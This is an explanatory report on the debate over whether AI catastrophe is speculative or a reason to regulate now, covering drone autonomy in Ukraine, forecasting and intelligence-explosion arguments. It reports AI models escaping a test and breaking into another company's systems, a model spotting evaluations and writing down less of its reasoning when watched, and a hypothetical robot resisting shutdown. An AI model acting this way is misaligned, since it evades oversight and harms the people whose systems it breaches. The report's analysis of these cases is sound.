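# Is AI risk speculative, or a reason to regulate now? The debate and the drones of the war in Ukraine

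## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things people once thought needed a human mind, such as recognising an object in a photograph or writing a program. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much harm these systems could do, and about whether lawmakers should act before the worst of the predicted harm has occurred. Some say that fears of an AI catastrophe are science fiction and that rules should wait for evidence. Others reply that this is already happening in Ukraine, where Russian and Ukrainian forces attack each other with drones and software on some of the drones recognises targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, makes nearly the same reply on its website, where it writes that autonomous weapons "are not a work of science fiction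 from a distant dystopian future".

Both claims can be true, since the people who make them are often talking about different machines. Those who say "science fiction" usually mean a future system that outthinks people and escapes their control. Those who point to Ukraine may mean a small program on a cheap aircraft, trained to recognize a truck or a fuel tank. Sometimes they mean a remotely piloted drone, which a person steers by radio or cable through the moment of attack and which may carry no AI at all. A drone can hit a truck without a general-purpose AI model such as Claude or GPT, which can do many kinds of task. But most people now have these models in mind when they argue about AI law.

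### Catastrophe, misuse and loss of control

In this report, an AI catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death, or the permanent loss of human control, that AI systems cause or enable. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. Loss of control means that an AI system acts in a way its operators did not authorise and cannot readily stop or correct.

Catastrophe refers to the size of a harm, while misuse and loss of control refer to how it happens. Either could cause a catastrophe, but most cases of either would fall far short of one. If a drone veers off and destroys one of its own side's trucks, and the crew cannot call it back, that is loss of control on a very small scale. An army that sends the same drone against an enemy fuel depot is doing harm on purpose, which is closer to misuse, though soldiers would object to that word if the target is lawful. Most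 of what drones do in Ukraine is intentional harm. This matters to the debate because the best-known predictions of catastrophe concern systems that do what nobody intended.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that, "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". Engaging a target means applying force to it. The weapon's sensors measure properties such as heat, shape or speed, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of object such as a military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

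The United States has a nearly identical definition. The Department of Defense's internal policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that "human operator" in the 2012 version had become "operator", but the change seems to make little difference, since the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

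Neither definition requires AI. A mine that explodes when a vehicle passes over it meets the ICRC's definition, as do certain ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles on their own. (The Pentagon's Directive excludes mines.) When the Directive was last revised, a US official said that not all autonomous weapons will use AI (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). A weapon can also use AI without being autonomous. For example, a remotely piloted drone may use AI to outline vehicles on the pilot's screen but leave every choice to the pilot.

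The hard cases lie between the two. Many of the drones in Ukraine are FPV (first-person-view) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. They usually carry an explosive and are destroyed in the attack. Electronic warfare, which jams or deceives radio and satellite signals, can cut the pilot off in the last seconds. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target and software steers the drone through the last stretch of flight, even if the link fails. Neither definition counts this as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC holds that autonomy in "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous, and the Pentagon lists terminal guidance among the features of a semi-autonomous weapon, provided that an operator selected the target.

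Whether a weapon counts as autonomous then depends on what it means to select a target. The Pentagon lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to attack within it. A model of tank does not count as such a group. So a drone sent to destroy a particular column of tanks on a road is semi-autonomous, while the same drone sent to destroy any tank it finds in a valley is autonomous, even though the software might be identical. The Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the wording does not settle, in which drones are sent after a known formation of tanks that has scattered by the time they arrive, and they begin to search for its members one by one.

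People also describe these arrangements by the person's place in the "loop" of decisions that leads to an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds by itself, but a person can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories roughly as follows.

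| System | Who or what chooses the target | Who or what steers the final approach | Place of the person | Pentagon's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot | The pilot | In the loop | Remotely operated platform |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The pilot | Software | In the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon |
| Autonomous weapon with a supervisor | Software | Software | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon |
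| Autonomous weapon without one | Software | Software | Out of the loop | Autonomous weapon |

A weapon with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon under the Directive. The loop terms are not agreed legal classes, as Outlook India cautions, and they describe a weapon's use as much as its design. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack. An investigator could establish from the wreckage what such a drone was able to do, but perhaps not whether a person approved the strike.

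These lines may move, because President Trump has ordered an updated directive on autonomy in weapons, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, put the deadline in early September 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. The Pentagon has already revised its doctrine on targeting. Bloomberg reported, in an article that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the April 2026 revision describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which means a human on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The two statements are compatible, because the doctrine concerns the future and the official was speaking of the present.

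### Three meanings of "speculative"

A critic who calls a risk speculative may mean that the harm has never happened. That is true of human extinction, and would remain true until extinction occurred, whatever the cause. The lack of a past case has not always stopped lawmakers from acting. The ICRC points to two rules that states adopted before armies had widely used the weapons concerned: the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 on certain exploding bullets, and the ban on blinding lasers.

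The critic may mean instead that nobody can explain how the harm would come about. Blinding lasers were never speculative in this sense, because anyone could explain what a laser does to an eye, so the precedent supports those who fear an AI catastrophe less than it first seems to. They have to explain which system would do what, with what access to the world, and why people would fail to stop it. They can do at least part of this by argument and experiment, without waiting for a disaster.

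People who call AI risk speculative may instead mean that nobody can give it a defensible probability. Insurers can price house fires because houses burn every year, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. A risk can lack a defensible number even when everyone understands how it could happen; nuclear war is the usual example. People do estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, but they rely on judgement rather than on how often such events have occurred.

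Autonomous weapons have already been used, and the mechanism by which they can cause harm is known, so they are not speculative in either of those senses. It is much harder to estimate how often one would strike the wrong object in a given war, partly because, as Anews notes, public information does not always establish how far people were involved in particular attacks. In July 2026, a strike hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and investigators believe that software chose the target. A case like this can refute the claim that machines never choose targets, but it does not give a probability of extinction. Whether it helps to show a mechanism for extinction needs a separate argument.

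### Four things that "regulate now" can mean

The call for regulation is just as vague. It may mean rules on weapons. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties, which decide by consensus. CCW talks in Geneva in November 2026 ended in a mandate for two more years of work. The call may also mean rules on components and exports, meant to keep the small computers, cameras and chips that drones need out of an enemy's hands.

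Others want rules on general-purpose models, such as tests before release or a duty to report dangerous incidents. Some want rules on particular uses, whatever the technology. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can sufficiently predict, and those that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons only against certain types of target, for a limited time and over a limited area, and where no civilians are present. Companies can also try to restrict how their technology is used, as Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did in its February 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons.

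A rule may do nothing about the danger that prompted people to call for it. A law requiring developers to test general-purpose models would not cover a small vision program trained on pictures of trucks, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Existing texts already have such gaps. The Pentagon excludes cyber capabilities from Directive 3000.09, and the ICRC sets aside "decision support systems", the tools that advise a commander on what to attack. Militaries may well use general-purpose models for that job. Someone who cites Ukraine as a reason to regulate AI still has to say which of the four kinds of rule the example supports.

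### The science-fiction charge, 2015 to 2023

The best-known form of the charge that AI risk is speculative comes from Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, which first ran on the website Fusion in February 2015, quotes the remark at length. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from "turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The problem might be serious in hundreds or thousands of years, but it was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that". His objection was mainly that he saw nothing in the systems of the day that a researcher could work on, not that the danger was impossible. The harm he did expect was unemployment, as he had told an audience in San Francisco earlier that year, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence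 Will Put Us Out Of Work*.

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter through the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They judged that such weapons were feasible within years, not decades. Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI, made the same case that autumn in an article for CNN. *From CNN* (Conn, 2015) lists his five concerns, the first of which is that "killer robots are near".

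Ng's comparison began as a remark about superintelligence and was later applied to autonomous weapons. In his Quora answer *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng made it about "evil superintelligence". Fortune (2016) quoted him at a conference in March 2016 as saying that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". He seems still to have meant robots with minds of their own, since he went on to talk about how intelligent they might one day become. The following year, 116 technology figures wrote a letter urging the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, and *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) presented Ng's remark as the opposing view.

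The remark was already out of date as an answer to that letter. In the early 1990s Israel had a drone, the Harpy, that could find and destroy enemy radars by itself, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The Pentagon had issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The remark was more reasonable as an answer to people who feared superintelligence, given what AI systems could do in 2015.

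That fear gained more prominent backers in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their support made it harder to dismiss the worry as coming from outsiders who did not understand the technology, though a critic could answer that the companies had an interest in making their products sound powerful. The statement did not explain how AI might cause extinction, estimate how likely that was, or propose a particular law, whereas the researchers of 2015 had asked for a ban on a specific kind of weapon. By 2023 "AI risk" covered both requests, and a person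 could support one without supporting the other.

### Four positions

Some people consider an AI catastrophe speculative and think lawmakers should wait for evidence of harm, because rules written for hypothetical systems will also burden those already in use. Others want precautionary rules before there is proof, because some harms would be too large or too permanent to learn from afterwards. A third group is less concerned with either forecast and argues that weapons that select their own targets are already in use and are reason enough to regulate. A fourth argues that new limits would bind only the states and companies that obey them, giving an advantage to those that do not.

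## The view that catastrophe is speculation and rules should wait

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the fullest statement of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect it, like electricity and the internet, to transform the economy over decades while people stay in charge of it. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. But in a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid thing to worry about and said he was glad that people were researching them.

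Others who doubt the forecasts of catastrophe start from different premises and want different laws. Andrew Ng, in his remark about Mars, objected that he saw nothing to work on yet. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for disputing claims of rapid progress, shares much of LeCun's doubt about language models, but he asked the US Senate in May 2023 for a safety review before companies release powerful systems widely. President Trump only partly belongs in this group. He rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026 because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, and a person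 could share that fear while believing the danger is real.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want some rules now. They want governments to require developers of high-stakes systems to be open about them and companies to report harmful incidents. They mainly oppose limits on who may build or release a model. As a review in the legal journal Jotwell notes, their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

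### The slow work of putting a technology to use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, such as the language model, building products with it, and the slower process of people adopting those products. A method can improve overnight, they argue, but harm and benefit come mostly from use. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because they had to rearrange their factories around it. People have more reason to adopt a product slowly where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis from the software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

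They apply this to the best-known story of catastrophe, in which someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible and it seizes the world's resources to do so. The system would need a great deal of power, which they argue people would give it only after it had performed reliably in less important work. If a robot robbed a shop because its owner had told it to fetch paperclips quickly, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

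The economic part of the argument has held up well. Prospect recalls that Geoffrey Hinton said nine years earlier that people should stop training radiologists, a forecast he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did then. Narayanan told Persuasion that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing because much of the job is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, written after OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with claimed answers to 377 open questions in mathematics, still describes mainstream businesses as slow to adopt AI.

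However, the danger need not grow at the same pace as the economy. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves made a more important concession in May 2026. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they wrote that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, which can include staff training and regulatory approval.

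An incident in July 2026 also weakened the claim that harm comes mostly from use. AI models escaped an internal security test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was for internal research only, so no customer had adopted it. The harm fell far short of a catastrophe, but it came at the stage when, according to the paperclip argument, developers should be finding faults safely.

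Narayanan and Kapoor regard deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only while people are testing it, as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez reports worrying test results for OpenAI's model Astra. The model could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. These results do not show that Astra deceived anyone, but the testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe. OpenAI released it anyway, so even if deception proves to be an engineering problem, a company released a powerful model before engineers had solved it.

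### Probabilities without a basis

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* in The Indian Express. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that policy should give such estimates no weight.

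They argue that a forecaster can support a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past cases, which do not exist for extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the number from a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, but nobody has such a model of technical progress and politics. The third is personal judgement, which varies enormously from person to person. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", someone with training and a strong record in predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off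 the graph. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money offered for success, but few changed their minds.

A policymaker also cannot simply trust the forecaster with the best record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If the true chance is one in a million, the second overstates it by a factor of ten thousand. But the two disagree on few events, and only slightly in absolute terms, so luck on the other questions hides the difference in their scores. If the second forecaster's floor is ε, the average difference in score is about ε² under the logarithmic rule, a common way of grading forecasts, while the effect of luck on an average of N forecasts shrinks only as 1/√N. Telling the two apart therefore takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred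 million for a floor of 1 per cent. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because the imaginary forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would match wherever the true probability was above 1 per cent, and most of the luck would cancel out. By similar arithmetic, about a hundred thousand forecasts would then be enough, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with less than a 1 per cent chance. A tournament could conceivably collect a thousand, but it would measure skill only at forecasting familiar kinds of rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor's better objection is that this skill may not carry over to an event unlike any before it.

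*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, replies that probabilities make forecasters accountable, since others can see later who was right about AI progress. That is a fair defence of most forecasts, but if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it. A reader's comment beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises the harder problem that uncertainty affects the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a judgement about something that has never happened. The small number of deaths from AI so far doesn't justify confidence either. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend drawn from those deaths would describe current systems, whereas people fear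 future ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. This is a reasonable principle of government, but neither it nor their definition of "speculative" implies that the risk is low. In *AI as Normal Technology* they call a risk speculative when its true size may be zero and research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. Such a risk can deserve a good deal of attention while researchers are still measuring it.

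A government can also act without estimating the probability of catastrophe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI and recommends tools for handling uncertainty that do not ask experts for probabilities. The Indian Express doubts Hubinger's figure, yet holds that "rejecting the prediction does not require rejecting the precaution". The critique is strongest against arguments for strict rules that rest on multiplying a guessed probability by billions of lives to get a result that outweighs every other concern, and nothing that happened in 2026 has made that calculation more reliable.

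### What rules for imagined systems would cost

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is a normal technology and answered that it is not. Narayanan and Kapoor read this answer as support for restricting what companies may release. Their reply, the May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, calls a government measure "extraordinary" if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the more justification it needs.

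People who hold this view expect one restriction to lead to another. Suppose a government tries to keep dangerous abilities from criminals by requiring developers of powerful models to have a licence. Because the main techniques are public, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones, the government must then restrict downloads too, and perhaps later the publication of research. Criminals can ignore the licence requirement, while law-abiding developers lose access. A few large companies remain, and a flaw in one company's model affects every product that depends on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which it feared would protect criminals. It eventually gave up most of the restrictions, and encryption later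 made online banking possible.

Some critics think the large companies would welcome such rules. Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, accuses a handful of them of using fear to keep everyone else out of the technology. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* observes that a regulatory pause would partly preserve OpenAI and Anthropic's lead just as both prepare to go public, though it does not dismiss the safety concerns. The companies' interest is a good reason to check who drafted a rule and whom it exempts, but it has no bearing on whether the danger exists.

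How much a rule hurts small developers depends on its wording. Requiring a licence for every model could ruin them, but a duty that applied only above a very high level of spending on training would not affect them. AI may also have a physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, although Narayanan and Kapoor suggest otherwise. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models for about ten years and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports their argument that governments might be able to enforce the pause because very few companies control much of the supply chain. The pause would be an extraordinary measure and would do nothing about models that people have already downloaded, but it might be feasible.

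Early rules can work, and *AI as Normal Technology* describes a case in which they did. American officials began to oversee self-driving cars while the technology was still developing, and could take away a company's licence. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the officials' foresight. They also cite automated trading, where regulators introduced new curbs only after the Flash Crash of 2010. The cost of regulation is therefore a strong argument against bans and general licences, but a much weaker one against light supervision that starts early.

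### Resilience, and rules on uses

Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They would place most defences where an attack reaches its target. A model has no way to determine whether a persuasive email it is asked to write is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can look for suspicious patterns in incoming mail, and a browser can block the malicious site that an email links to. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which helps whether or not the customer used AI. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer laws on particular uses, such as medical devices or cars, to laws on models. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reaches a similar position from the study of environmental alarms. It finds that new risks usually resembled old ones and that workable remedies were more readily available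 than either side admitted.

The Hugging Face case gives this approach some support. When the company tried to analyse the attack with tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, the tools' safety restrictions blocked the work, and its staff turned to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. A developer could keep restrictions meant for attackers from blocking defenders by giving trusted defenders special access, so the case is not a reason to abandon all restrictions.

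Resilience also needs funding. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has done little, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They do not expect the transition to be smooth. This inaction is perhaps the weakest point in the case for waiting, since a government that neither restricts dangerous models nor strengthens its hospitals' computers has no policy. They and many of their opponents could agree on this, as both sides want more transparency and independent audits, and neither has seen much federal action.

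### Extinction and present harms

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that talk of extinction distracts from harms that people can already observe. Narayanan and Kapoor list other neglected problems, including discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They argue that these problems matter far more than the catastrophic scenarios if AI is a normal technology.

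Military AI could be on that list too. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments and the public have not settled how much AI risk they will accept, and that technologists have been deciding for them, against long-established norms. The worry, as its title indicates, is that talk of AI safety weakens the standards that protect national security. Militaries already had strict ways to judge whether a dangerous system was fit for use. If developers can replace these with their own thresholds, a weapon may pass a test for distant catastrophic risks that has little to do with whether it can recognise a truck.

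It is difficult to show that attention to one danger takes attention away from another, and fear of the larger danger may also lead people to deal with the smaller one. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, compare AI's importance to that of nuclear weapons in the Cold War and note that American and Chinese officials returned to talks about AI in May. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, argues that the incidents of 2026 justify both fear and aggressive regulation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes the opposite complaint, that comparing AI with nuclear technology places too much emphasis on weapons. Supporters of the distraction argument would need to show that lawmakers dropped or delayed a rule on present harms because they were busy with extinction. The more limited claim,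 that developers should not set the safety standards for weapons, does not depend on the distraction argument.

### The answer to the drone example

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of *AI as Normal Technology* because it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. Someone who shares their view can still use their categories to answer people who cite Ukraine as a reason to regulate now. They define a misaligned system as one that acts against the intent of its developer or user. A drone that destroys an enemy fuel truck has done what its crew wanted, so it is not misaligned. If the software picks a petrol station that the crew never meant to hit, that is a weapons accident, and the remedy is better testing and limits on where and when soldiers may use such weapons. A program that recognises trucks cannot copy itself to another computer or acquire resources. A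 person could therefore consistently support a strict treaty on autonomous weapons and oppose licences for general-purpose models.

This is a good answer to the claim that the drones prove AI is already running out of control, but a weaker defence of waiting, because war removes some of the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. They expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in lesser ones. But an army losing drones to jamming may accept software that often fails, because the drones would probably miss without it. They also argue that countries have little reason to race each other into careless use of civilian AI, because the accidents would happen at home. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, set off no arms race. Drones belong with the weapons in that comparison, and the people they hit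 by mistake are often not the attacker's own.

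## The view that catastrophic risks need rules before there is proof

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell make a case for regulation that depends little on the use of AI in drones. They are concerned with systems more capable than any that exist today, and they want governments to make rules while people can still control such systems. Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, starts from an ordinary engineering fault, in which developers give a machine an objective that leaves out something people care about. If the machine is weak, it does some damage and someone switches it off, but a machine that is good at planning may plan to stay on, since it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. Russell's example is a robot that is told to fetch coffee and cannot do so if it is switched off.

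This could happen even if the machine were not conscious and hated no one. It would need enough power to resist people, though, so Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to the paperclip story applies here too. One reply is that AI companies may already be handing over such power by letting AI do more and more of the work of building AI.

### AI that builds AI

In September 2026, Hinton and Bengio published a paper on this possibility with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and others. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the British research organisation GovAI, explains how it could happen. Only thousands of people now research the most advanced AI. Once AI systems can do that work, companies can run many copies at once, which could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. These would help build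 better systems, which would do still more research. The paper calls the result an intelligence explosion if it fits years of progress into months or less.

According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), the paper estimates that, without obstacles, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half, so a year's research would take about five weeks. But progress could be slower because models still cheat and disobey instructions, data and computing power are scarce, and training a large model takes three months or more. The paper says the explosion has not begun, though the newest systems are probably approaching the point at which it could. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos* adds that the paper calls its own evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. Some of that evidence comes from the companies.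 Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent in five months, but no outsider has confirmed the figure.

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts the most extreme version of the idea, in which capability rises towards infinity on a fixed date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this depends on the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one system to its successor. Infinite growth would require infinitely many generations, and these can fit into a finite period only if generation times shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite. If training alone always takes three months, n generations take at least 3n months and the capability curve never becomes vertical.

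However, growth can be faster than exponential without becoming vertical. Suppose that each generation takes three months, and that the first doubles capability, the second triples it and the third quadruples it. Capability would then be 24 times greater after nine months. A legislature can easily spend that long on one bill, so Ord's result rules out the most dramatic forecast but offers little reassurance to people who worry about the speed of government.

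### Harm that leaves no second chance

Safety rules usually follow accidents. After a plane crash, for example, investigators study the wreck and engineers fix the fault in the rest of the fleet. This works because any one crash leaves most aircraft and nearly all flyers unharmed. After human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it, and after a permanent loss of control, people might understand the mistake but be unable to correct it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected a gradual and safe transition, now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as he put it in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

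People could also lose the chance to prevent a catastrophe some time before it happens. If AI systems did most AI research, people would have less time to notice faults and would know less about how the systems worked. Olson (2026) reports a warning of this kind from AI pioneers in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. People could also lose the chance for political reasons. GovAI notes that a country or company with a decisive lead might escape the checks that normally limit its power.

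Delay can do irreversible harm too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). If he is right, people will die in every year of delay whom those cures would have saved. Anyone who argues for early rules because a catastrophe would be irreversible therefore has to explain why preventing it matters more than preventing these deaths. The usual answer is that people can shorten a delay if it proves to be a mistake, and that a civilisation that survives will still find the cures.

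Part of the argument is that much of the best evidence about dangerous AI systems comes from building more capable ones, so a demand for proof may mean that developers have to create the danger to demonstrate it. Astronomers, by contrast, could wait for better measurements of the asteroid YR4 because waiting did not make an impact more likely.

### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what will go wrong with it. By the time they do know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. A law written then would have dealt with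 dust and missed almost everything people now dislike about cars.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. The report, published in February, recommends no particular policy. It judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control but were improving in some of them, such as working without supervision.

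AI is already becoming hard to remove. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

Yet Amodei also thinks people can act too early. The 2023 call to pause AI, which Bengio and Russell signed, made little sense to him because the models of the time could not plan or deceive well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. He compares studying the dangers in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In January 2026 he still criticized the language of earlier "doomerism" as "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), though he added that real danger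 was considerably closer than in 2023. He now believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could use the time to study models that do misbehave.

This is a good reason to think researchers would have learned little from a pause in 2023, but a weaker reason for governments to have done nothing. It takes years to train inspectors and pass laws. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Governments could have started on some of those tools three years earlier without slowing anyone down.

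*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton, Russell and others, suggested a way around the dilemma. Governments would write strict requirements in advance, which would take effect automatically if AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. Such a law would impose little burden if the sceptics are right. Its weak point is the trigger, because regulators have to measure dangerous abilities reliably and some models can detect when they are being tested.

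A government without an AI law may still intervene, but less predictably. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Opponents of early rules probably have even more reason to object to such interventions, because companies could not read the standard beforehand.

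### The calls of 2026 to slow down

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Willison, a programmer who follows the industry, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Clark and Pachocki. The signatories write that society "may need the option to buy time", a phrase that Reece (2026) highlights. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not call for a pause.

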